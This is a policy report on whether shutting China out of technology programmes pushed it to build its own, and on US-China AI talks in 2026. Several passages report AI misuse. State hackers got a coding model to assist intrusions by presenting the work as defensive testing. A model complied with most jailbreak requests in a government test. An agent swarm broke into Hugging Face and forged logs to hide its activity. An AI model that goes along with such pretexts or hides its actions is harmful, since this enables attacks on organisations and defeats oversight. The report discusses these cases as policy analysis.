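In April 2011 the US Congress barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies. Congress has kept renewing the ban, named after Virginia congressman Frank Wolf, who was behind it, in its spending laws. Later versions allow exceptions if NASA or the science office certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the contact would not give China sensitive technology.

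Chinese scientists lost joint projects with NASA because of the Wolf Amendment, which also made it very unlikely that Chinese astronauts would visit the International Space Station. China built its own station, Tiangong, launching the first module in April 2021 and finishing the basic structure in late 2022.

China would almost certainly have built a space station even without the 2011 amendment. Its leaders had approved a human spaceflight programme in 1992 whose last stage was a permanent station, and China launched a small test station only five months after the amendment passed. China had also never been a partner in the international station, so its exclusion did not begin in 2011. The ban may have made Tiangong larger or more urgent, but the dates cannot show whether it did.

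The ban also hurt American researchers. Those with NASA funding could not apply to study the rocks that China brought back from the Moon in 2020 until NASA obtained an exception in 2023. Two blocs have formed around lunar exploration. The United States leads one under the Artemis Accords of 2020, and China and Russia agreed in 2021 to build a research station together. Russia's quarrels with the West probably contributed as much to the second bloc as the Wolf Amendment did.

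### Galileo and BeiDou

Satellite navigation is a closer parallel to AI, because many countries depended on a service that one government could withdraw. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that the possibility of denial was enough to drive both friends and rivals to build alternatives, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe funded Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou.

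China also tried sharing, joining Galileo in 2003 and pledging €200 million. But in 2007 the project's private financing collapsed. The European Union took over, reserved the main contracts for European companies, and gave China no part in managing the system and no access to its encrypted government signal. China had spent only part of the money it had pledged.

By then China was well advanced on BeiDou. It had approved the first version in 1994 and launched two satellites in 2000, three years before it joined Galileo. In April 2007 it launched the first satellite of a more ambitious version, for which it claimed frequencies that Europe also wanted for Galileo's government signal. BeiDou began serving the Asia-Pacific region in 2012 and the whole world in 2020, at a reported cost of about $10 billion.

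The European decision cannot have started BeiDou, though it may have made Chinese officials less willing to rely on anyone else. China's dependence on GPS is a more likely reason for the program. The partnership also supports the case for exclusion, since Reuters reported in 2013 that China had used its European contacts to obtain know-how for BeiDou.

### The response teams' forum

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is an international association through which CERTs and company security teams exchange warnings. In September 2019 it suspended the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. The US government had put Huawei on an export blacklist that May, and FIRST, which is registered in the United States, concluded that it could no longer share unpublished technical information with the company.

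Huawei lost early warnings and informal contact with other teams. This also put its customers at risk, because telephone companies across Europe, Africa and Asia ran their networks on its equipment. The US government recognised the danger and issued a temporary licence that let American companies tell Huawei about flaws in equipment already in use. The licence may be the clearest precedent for exempting warnings from the restrictions placed on a rival.

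Huawei's 2019 suspension from FIRST, the international forum for computer security response teams, explains little of what Huawei or China built. Huawei released its own operating system that year because the US trade blacklist threatened its access to Google's Android, and it had begun the work years earlier. China had set up national databases of software flaws in 2009, a decade before the suspension.

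In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) suspended all its Russian and Belarusian members. Russian teams lost access to the forum's mailing lists and meetings just as attacks on Russian networks were increasing. They could fall back on a national system for detecting and handling attacks, which President Putin had ordered in 2013. In May 2022 he ordered state bodies and important companies to stop using security products from "unfriendly" countries by 2025. The war and the departure of Western suppliers explain that order better than the suspension does.

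### Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008 Microsoft has told selected security companies about flaws in its products shortly before releasing patches. The companies use the time to update their own products to detect attacks. In 2012 Microsoft expelled one member, the Chinese company Hangzhou DPtech, for leaking details of a Windows flaw. It suspected that another leak had preceded a wave of attacks on its Exchange email servers in 2021.

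The third suspected leak concerned SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. A Vietnamese researcher demonstrated the flaws at a contest in May 2025. Microsoft notified its partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Attackers began using the flaws on 7 July, the day before Microsoft released patches. They soon found a way round the patches and broke into more than 400 organisations, including the American agency that looks after nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China.

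In August 2025 Microsoft said it would stop sending demonstration exploits to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, which requires reports within 48 hours. Those companies now get a general written description at the same time as the patch. At least a dozen Chinese companies had been in the programme through which Microsoft shared the exploits.

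The timing of the attacks is suspicious, but nobody has published proof that a Chinese partner leaked the details. The attackers might have found the flaws themselves or learned of them from somebody else. The restriction puts Chinese customers who run Microsoft software at greater risk, because their security products may recognise new attacks later than American products do.

China has no obvious replacement for this programme, since only Microsoft can give advance notice of its own patches. But Chinese companies had been looking for flaws in Windows for years, and in 2018 China stopped its researchers from entering foreign hacking contests and started its own, the Tianfu Cup.

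### Which came first

| Exclusion | Nearest domestic alternative | Work on it began |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf Amendment, 2011 | Tiangong space station | 1992 |
| Smaller role in Galileo, from 2007 | BeiDou | 1994 |
| Huawei and FIRST, 2019 | Chinese databases of software flaws | 2009 |
| Russian members and FIRST, 2022 | Russian national response system | 2013 |
| Microsoft's limits, 2025 | Chinese hacking contest | 2018 |

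In every case, the excluded state or its companies had started on an alternative years before the exclusion. These cases therefore give little support to the usual warning that exclusion drives a rival to build its own technology, and equally little to the usual hope that exclusion will keep the technology from the rival, at least for states as large as China and Russia. The alternatives differ in how well they replace what was lost. BeiDou does everything that China wanted from Galileo, but a national database does not give Huawei same-day access to what a response team in Japan has noticed.

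### The request in Singapore

In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment held an unofficial dialogue in Singapore, where a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Mythos, and the company refused. The New York Times reported the exchange the following month. According to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, US officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. Officials at the White House National Security Council were alarmed when they heard of it.

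The think tank's request suggests that someone in China wanted access, but it is unclear from the public accounts what form of access the think tank had in mind. Asking Anthropic's engineers to test a few Chinese banks would be very different from asking for the model itself. The American officials also do not appear to have given evidence that Beijing was behind the request. Whether or not it was, a request made in an unofficial meeting is useful to a government because it can learn the answer without asking officially.

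### Reactions in Beijing

Chinese officials fear that the United States could use models like Mythos as weapons, and ask why Anthropic won't let China use them for normal purposes, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). They were also drawing up countermeasures, including sanctions on American developers, in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* adds that Beijing had no immediate plans to use them and wanted a friendly atmosphere before President Xi's visit to the United States in September. Officials were anxious about the model but prepared for a trade dispute, which is some evidence against the darkest prediction of how an excluded power would react.

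Some Chinese observers complain more generally that the United States seeks agreed limits when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports this view, and its writer has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries. Some Chinese experts also worry that joint testing of models would let Americans gather intelligence on Chinese companies. If so, even people who resent being refused the tool would be suspicious of an American offer to inspect Chinese code.

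#### 360's tools

The quickest commercial response came from 360, the Chinese security company that counted WannaCry infections in 2017. In the weeks around the Mythos announcement, it said its AI system had helped it find close to 1,000 unknown vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* describes the most striking, a critical flaw in Microsoft Office that had supposedly gone unnoticed for eight years before the system found it within minutes. But 360 also claimed to have discovered a Windows flaw that Microsoft credits to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea.

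Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, analysed the claims and thinks the system speeds up separate stages of the work, as Google's Big Sleep does, but does not reason through a whole attack as Mythos can. He told Bloomberg that the underlying abilities were maturing even if the company had exaggerated (Insurance Journal, 2026).

At a conference in Beijing in June, 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented Tulongfeng, which searches for vulnerabilities, and Yitianzhen, which automates defence. Zhou said that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities. OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* notes the company's claim that the Chinese authorities had validated more than 100 of them, which would be about 3 per cent. The rest may also be real, since the authorities may have checked only a small share. Without a breakdown like the one Anthropic published for its own findings, nobody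 can compare Tulongfeng with Anthropic's system.

Zhou admitted that the best Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind the best Western ones, though he did not say how he measured this. His company tries to make up the difference by combining models with security experts and automated tools. The DARPA finalists took a similar approach.

He also compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* quotes him saying that such a capability "must not be left solely in the hands of others". He warned of "one-sided transparency", in which Americans could see every weakness in Chinese systems while China stayed blind, and cited the June export order as proof that Washington wanted a monopoly. Although Zhou sells the remedy for the danger he describes, his argument follows the security dilemma exactly, because he treats a programme that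 Anthropic calls defensive as a reason to acquire the means of attack.

The best guess is that 360 would have built similar tools even if Anthropic had not withheld Mythos in April 2026, and that the shock of Mythos brought the company more attention and probably more money. 360 announced the first of its tools early that year, so at least some of the work must have come before April. But Anthropic had already blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its other services in 2025, so this early work doesn't show what 360 would have done without any exclusion.

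#### Alliances at home

Other Chinese institutions have begun to pool their efforts. A group of technology companies and state-backed bodies formed the Rock Shield initiative, which aims to make domestic software platforms work together and to secure their supply chain. Xidian University joined with eight universities, Huawei, Alibaba and the security company QiAnXin to train specialists, and the group opened a range for practising attack and defence on simulated networks. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) presents these efforts as preparation for war, in a tone hostile to the Chinese government. Western universities and companies run similar ranges, and training more defenders is hardly sinister in itself, but a foreign government cannot tell whether the training is mainly for attack or for defence.

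The alliances look in some ways like a Chinese Project Glasswing, with a security industry and universities working on shared software, but much of that software is Chinese. If the Chinese share grows, fewer flaws will threaten both countries at once, and each country will gain less from the other's repairs.

Fear of an American monopoly also motivates some individual developers. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu mourns the loss of his craft to AI, calls the competition a "cruel arms race", and says he keeps working partly because he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI available to everyone. It is unclear from one post how many of his colleagues agree.

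### Effects on third countries

Most countries are in neither camp, and the restrictions on Mythos excluded nearly all of them at first. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have* (2026) warns that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American companies for their security. These countries could align with one of the two leading powers, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access, but that does not guarantee them access to the best model in a crisis. Chatham House would rather they work together by sharing information on threats, building teams that can help across borders and negotiating with AI companies as a group.

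It also notes reports that Anthropic had agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the financial regulators of the largest economies. China and Russia are members, so a briefing to the full board could have reached regulators in countries that may not use the model, although the contents of the briefing are not public.

Woodward and Rogoyski draw three conclusions from the June order, which cut off allies along with everyone else. First, a government can withdraw a running model without notice, and customers usually have no contractual remedy. Second, it can do so without publishing criteria or exempting its allies. Third, other administrations and companies are likely to follow the precedent. Anthropic restored foreign access to the public model, Fable 5, on 1 July, but by then France's president had warned that European governments could not build on models that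 might disappear overnight.

In their view, a country that loses access must defend itself against attackers who still have good tools, and its companies become less productive than foreign competitors. They add that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as old software and default passwords, so the danger lies mainly in the future. A ministry that has not installed last year's patches would gain little from access to Mythos.

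Few countries that are left out can solve the problem by building their own frontier model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year, so a government that can only just afford one today would need 8 to 43 times as much money in three years. They recommend combining cheaper measures, including negotiated guarantees of access, models run on domestic computers, regional pooling and ordinary good security.

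Open-weight models are the simplest insurance against being cut off, and the best of them are Chinese. Within days of the June order, Thorbecke (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that Chinese laboratories could now advertise themselves as more reliable as well as cheaper. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also predicts that countries that fear an American cut-off will turn to Chinese models. According to CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm*, customers in Europe and Asia are already looking for less erratic suppliers, but they may not switch, and many of them also distrust China.

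Third countries may not always have Chinese models to fall back on. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to stay freely downloadable. A country can keep running a model it has already downloaded, but that model would fall further behind newer ones every month. Third countries might then face two suppliers that could each refuse them access, and would have stronger reasons to join a bloc.

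### The case for keeping China out

Supporters of exclusion need it to last only long enough for defenders to repair the most important software, and early results suggest that even a few months are valuable. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026, when they had Mythos Preview, than in all of 2025. The company argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

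Anthropic's disclosure rules give a rough idea of how useful a lead is. The company publishes the details of a flaw within 135 days of reporting it. If China needs 180 days to match the model, only flaws that Anthropic reports in the first 45 days will pass that deadline before China catches up. If China needs a full year, flaws reported in the first 230 days will. Doubling the lead gives about five times as long to find and report flaws safely. Anthropic believes that tighter controls on chips and copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

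Access of any kind could shorten that lead. A rival that steals the parameters has the whole model, but one that can only send it questions can still train another model to imitate its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this, and has accused Alibaba of taking part. Alibaba has not responded. According to one report, Washington may also have feared distillation by the China-linked group that had supposedly gained access to Mythos. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* traces that report to a single source.

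China's record of intrusion adds to the distrust. Volt Typhoon spent years inside American infrastructure. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding tool against about 30 companies and government bodies. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. The hackers got the model to help by telling it that the work was defensive security testing. Such deception is a serious problem for any plan to give Chinese defenders supervised access, because the supervisor would have to tell a real defender from a well-prepared impostor. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized platforms that Chinese state hackers had used against critical infrastructure, according to a list of headlines from the Hoover Institution (2026).

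Restriction may also be reducing misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one involved its weaker models rather than Fable or the Mythos class.

Finally, Anthropic expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the United States has a large lead, because each side in a close race feels pressure to skip precautions. It also doubts Chinese safeguards. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. If Chinese laboratories release tools with such weak protection, an American developer has some reason to doubt that they would protect a borrowed one well.

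### How the objections stand up

Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to hold back, so its policy would also protect its sales, though that does not make the policy wrong. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, who compared the four American decisions on nuclear locks, accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as doctrine and being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. The claim that talks go best from a position of strength is especially doubtful, because Washington had an enormous lead over China in nuclear weapons in the 1990s and the two countries still failed to agree on sharing locks.

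Many critics say controls cannot work for long. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for Lawfare, argue that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that rivals will get round any single point of control, and recommends several layers, including limits on who can use a running model. OODA Loop thinks restrictions may slow rivals but will not stop them. Supporters of exclusion mostly want delay, so OODA Loop concedes much of their case. Its objection is stronger against plans that rely on a permanent lead.

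Woodward and Rogoyski compare the controls with those that the United States placed on strong encryption in the 1990s and largely dropped by 2000, after the knowledge had spread through publications and free software. The comparison fits open-weight models well but the next frontier model less well. An encryption program ran on any computer, while training a frontier model requires huge numbers of advanced chips, which are easier to control.

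A stronger objection is that exclusion may keep out the wrong people. A Chinese hospital that obeys the rules cannot use Anthropic's services, while a state hacker with a false identity or a company with hidden accounts may get some access. Bloomberg found that the ban on Chinese-controlled companies did not seem to have stopped them from using Anthropic's products. The stricter checks for Mythos probably keep out more impostors, but they also keep out every honest Chinese defender.

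A country excluded from the model still gets much of the benefit. China Books Review's *Before parity* points out that China gains when developers patch software that the whole world uses. But it loses help with its own software, including large platforms whose built-in surveillance features give attackers more ways in. The essay supports keeping the American lead for now, but warns that China's incentive to sabotage grows the further behind it thinks it is. It suggests giving some important Chinese companies tightly controlled help.

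The danger of copying and the record of intrusion are good reasons not to give China the model, and reasonable ones to refuse remote access for now, but they are poor reasons to withhold a warning that an attack is spreading or to avoid telling a Chinese manufacturer about a flaw in its own routers. Washington has made this distinction before, in the 2019 licence that let American companies warn Huawei.

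### What a comparison would need

None of these cases shows what would have happened if the excluded country had been let in. China was left out of the International Space Station and built its own, but it might have built one even if it had been invited.

Russia offers a partial comparison. In the early 1990s it was planning a successor to its Mir space station. The United States invited it into the international project in 1993, and the central module of the planned Russian station became part of the shared one. Including Russia seems to have absorbed a rival's programme, although Russia was also too poor to continue alone. Europe, by contrast, built Galileo even though it had always been free to use GPS, which belonged to a close ally. A country may want its own system because it has been refused access, because it fears being refused later, or simply because it can afford one.

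Researchers could gather better evidence for AI by scanning the internet to see how quickly servers in different countries install a patch. They could then compare China with countries whose companies joined Glasswing, before and after April 2026. If Anthropic ever admitted Chinese organisations in stages, comparing those admitted with those still waiting would be fairer, because both groups would work under the same laws and use much of the same software. Harm to systems that only China uses would be the hardest to measure, because Chinese rules restrict what researchers may publish about unrepaired flaws, and outsiders have little reason to look for flaws in these systems unless they mean to attack.

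## What the United States and China have negotiated on AI

By early December 2026 the United States and China had put three points about AI in writing: humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the two governments should hold a dialogue on AI, and they should set up an incident channel for notifying each other of dangerous AI events. The other understandings described below were reported in remarks by one side's officials or by an anonymous source.

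| Point | In writing from both governments | Otherwise known from |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Yes | – |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Yes | – |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Yes | – |
| Laboratories to "police themselves" | No | One anonymous source |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | No | A speech by the US Treasury secretary |
| "Guardrails" for AI | No | President Trump |
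| Humans involved in military decisions | No | A television interview with the Treasury secretary |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and Foreign Ministry diplomats led the Chinese one. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". In their accounts of the talks, the Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

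The change of president is the usual explanation for the lack of further talks, but it only covers the period after January 2025. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes an official of the outgoing Biden administration who urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found that "they didn't seem particularly interested in it". The complaints in Geneva may better explain the eight months before January 2025, since the Americans had come to discuss dangers and the Chinese also wanted to discuss chips.

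During those eight months the two presidents did agree on one point. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise required little of either government, because neither had announced any plan to let a machine launch its missiles, and it included no way to verify compliance.

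### Beijing, May 2026

The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 caused alarm in Washington and Beijing. Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, this alarm led officials from the two countries to quietly discuss reopening talks on an emergency channel. The Carnegie Endowment noted that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of large-scale AI attacks on American banks. That concern may help explain why the Treasury rather than the State Department led the talks.

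On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to The Standard. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he also said that the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its governance. Guo gave no date or agenda. Two months later, Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that the governments had still announced few details.

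Chow also quotes Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who argues that the United States should talk to China out of self-preservation. American officials would learn where Chinese AI was heading and where it was vulnerable, and Chu speaks openly of exploiting those vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to say little about weaknesses in Chinese hospitals or banks.

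### What Washington wanted to discuss in September

Reuters reported the most ambitious American ideas on 5 September, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. According to an anonymous source briefed on the plans, the United States wanted to discuss working with China to monitor cyberattacks directed by AI. It had also floated asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to help prevent such attacks.

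The report does not explain how this would work. Laboratories might warn each other about users they had caught. If a company closed an attacker's account and shared the methods and internet addresses involved, the attacker could not simply move to a competitor in the other country. Such exchanges would be a real but limited form of shared defence, and would miss anyone running an open-weight model in private.

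The laboratories also have reasons to distrust one another. On 8 September three American agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their answers. China called the accusation groundless. If an American laboratory explained how it detects malicious users, it would be telling the accused companies how to avoid detection.

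### New York, 20 September

Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who is in charge of China's trade talks, led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one, accompanied by the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. They met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes an economic meeting and has only one sentence on AI. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI, held under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry evidently did not count the earlier talks in Geneva.

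The AI dialogue began as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Beijing chose He Lifeng, a trade negotiator, although Reuters had reported that it might choose Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates Chinese policy on technology and AI. That choice tied the dialogue to talks that both governments want to keep going, which may protect it. But He Lifeng does not run a computer emergency response team, and neither side has announced that its cyber security agencies took part.

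Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

### Washington, 24 to 26 September

Trump's public position was much less cooperative than Bessent's proposal. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, hours before meeting Xi, he posted "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and claimed that China took the same view. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this with Xi's call at the White House that day for AI to remain "always under human control".

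The written results came out after the summit. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. Its one sentence on the incident channel said the two countries "agreed to establish" it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two commitments.

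The White House also reported an agreement to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Xinhua's report keeps the term "artificial intelligence". Beijing may have agreed to the new name, but it has not used it in its own statements, which is a reason for caution about other agreements that only one side describes.

These were separate lists of outcomes, and the presidents did not sign an agreement on AI. They did agree that the two countries would sign a memorandum on how their militaries communicate in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

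### How the incident channel would work

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would be serious enough to report and what a notice would contain. Bessent's proposal of 20 September covered threats to national security, but the published sentence leaves out that condition. In November Bessent spoke of "serious incidents".

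Three kinds of event show how much the definition matters. In July a swarm of nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide its activity by forging logs. If such a swarm reached Chinese computers, Beijing would want immediate assurance that no American agency had sent it, and Washington would want to give that assurance. If criminals used a model to attack banks, both governments would also benefit from early warning. But if one government's own hackers used AI to get into the other's power grid, that government would be unlikely to disclose it. A channel can therefore help with accidents and crime, but it would do little about the intrusions each country fears most from the other.

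Nobody has publicly named the offices that would send and receive the notices. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help the two sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Sun thinks the channel can work without much trust, because it only requires the two countries to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. But it also requires officials to answer, and American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

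Another gap is that neither of the September texts requires developers to report anything to the channel. A developer will often be the first to learn that its model has attacked someone, and a government can't pass on a warning until someone tells it about the attack.

The channel was apparently not ready in November. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Russian state media, says Bessent described it in a speech on the 10th as a direct line that Washington and Beijing were setting up for timely warnings about serious incidents. By 5 December neither government had announced that the line was open or that anyone had used it. The encryption weaknesses that American agencies warned of on 2 December would have been an obvious first test of it.

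### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. A week earlier, Shi and Liu (2026) had reported in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* that the countries were still establishing their AI dialogue. The Chinese account of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), does not mention a session of the dialogue or any progress on the incident channel. In it, Xi calls for more communication to guard against AI risks and to keep AI under human control. The Chinese term for "super intelligence" appears only in Trump's reported remarks, where he proposes closer cooperation on it, as well as on farm products and energy.

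#### The "guardrails"

Trump gave a more definite account. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails, although Trump said they had not discussed what superintelligence means. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) gives the phrase as "joint guardrails" and adds that Trump provided no details. Trump warned the same day that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

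The US president had said in September that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail, so even talk of guardrails was a change for him. The term could mean a limit on what laboratories build, a rule about military use, or only the incident channel under another name. Until one of the governments specifies which, nobody can tell whether either is complying.

#### Humans and military decisions

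The most specific claim about Shenzhen came from US Treasury Secretary Bessent in a CNBC interview the next day. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

These are two different rules. The first would forbid a program that cuts an intruder off from a military network within a second, because the program makes a military decision without a human, but the second probably would not. Armed forces need that speed to defend their computers, so a government would want to know which rule it had accepted.

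Neither government has put the understanding in writing. The Chinese account does not mention military decisions, and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. The two sides have also not explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Xi may well have agreed in conversation, since the idea extends what he and Biden affirmed in Lima in 2024. But that narrower promise is better established because both governments published it.

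#### New restrictions on chips

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. The United States still allows licensed sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, but Bessent said that China had ordered few. Since December 2025, the United States has also led Pax Silica, an agreement on AI supply chains that includes countries such as Japan, South Korea and Australia but not China.

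Despite the restrictions, the presidents met and agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the restrictions among the threats to the détente. The next test is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

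### What each government wants

The American priority is to stay ahead of China. In June, Bessent said that China getting ahead was the biggest AI risk to the United States (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). After Shenzhen, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

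Within that limit, the United States wants early warning of incidents, help watching for AI-directed attacks and an end to the copying of its models. Bessent also expects the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Beijing wants safety talks that do not prevent it from catching up. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests for the September summit. Washington has tried to keep chip controls separate from the safety talks. During the May summit, Greer said chip controls were not a major topic, which a Fudan University analysis treats as part of an American effort to play the issue down. In July China launched an international AI organisation with 29 countries. The organisation presents itself to developing countries as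 a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

Chinese specialists who favour cooperation mostly argue for small steps. Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical work should continue alongside competition. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and warns that one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. The expert suggests exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about incidents, both of which Bessent also supports. Chinese officials have been much vaguer in public than these scholars about what they would exchange.

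The two governments' aims overlap most on preventing accidents and stopping criminals, and least on who should have the best technology. Access to defensive tools is part of the second, harder issue. Beijing sees it as similar to the dispute over chips, because the United States again decides who may have a useful technology. Washington worries that giving China access to an American model would shorten the lead that Bessent calls the best defence.

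### Shared defence, or talk about danger

So far the two countries have agreed to talk about the dangers of AI. Neither has promised in writing to repair software that both use, report flaws in the other's systems, or let the other's defenders use an AI model. Joint monitoring of attacks and information sharing between laboratories were the proposals closest to shared defence, but they are known only from an anonymous source and do not appear in the September texts.

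The incident channel could still become a minimal shared defensive arrangement for exchanging warnings, if its notices include enough technical detail. A message saying only that Washington did not send a swarm of AI agents might prevent retaliation, but it would not help a Chinese hospital keep the agents out. If the message also listed the addresses the agents were using and the flaw they exploited, the hospital's technicians could block them within hours. Response teams already exchange such details about ordinary attacks, so this would not require a new kind of cooperation, but the governments would have to connect the channel to people who can act on the warnings.

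An open model from China helped a Western company, Hugging Face, fend off OpenAI's agents in July without any agreement between governments. The day before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his staff had turned to the model after the safeguards of closed American models blocked them.

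## Designs proposed for a shared arrangement

Neither government has published a design for sharing AI defences, but researchers in both countries have. Their proposals indicate what informed people think rivals might accept, which is weaker evidence than the record of a scheme that has run. The table orders six designs by how much the parties would share. A "logical option" is a design that nobody appears to have proposed in print for rival states.

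| Design | What passes between the parties | Who proposes it for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of good practice | Methods for testing and securing models | American and Chinese researchers |
| Pledges with a "catch-up period" | Promises, and time for defenders to prepare | American and Chinese researchers |
| Clearing house | Reports of flaws, and repairs | Logical option |
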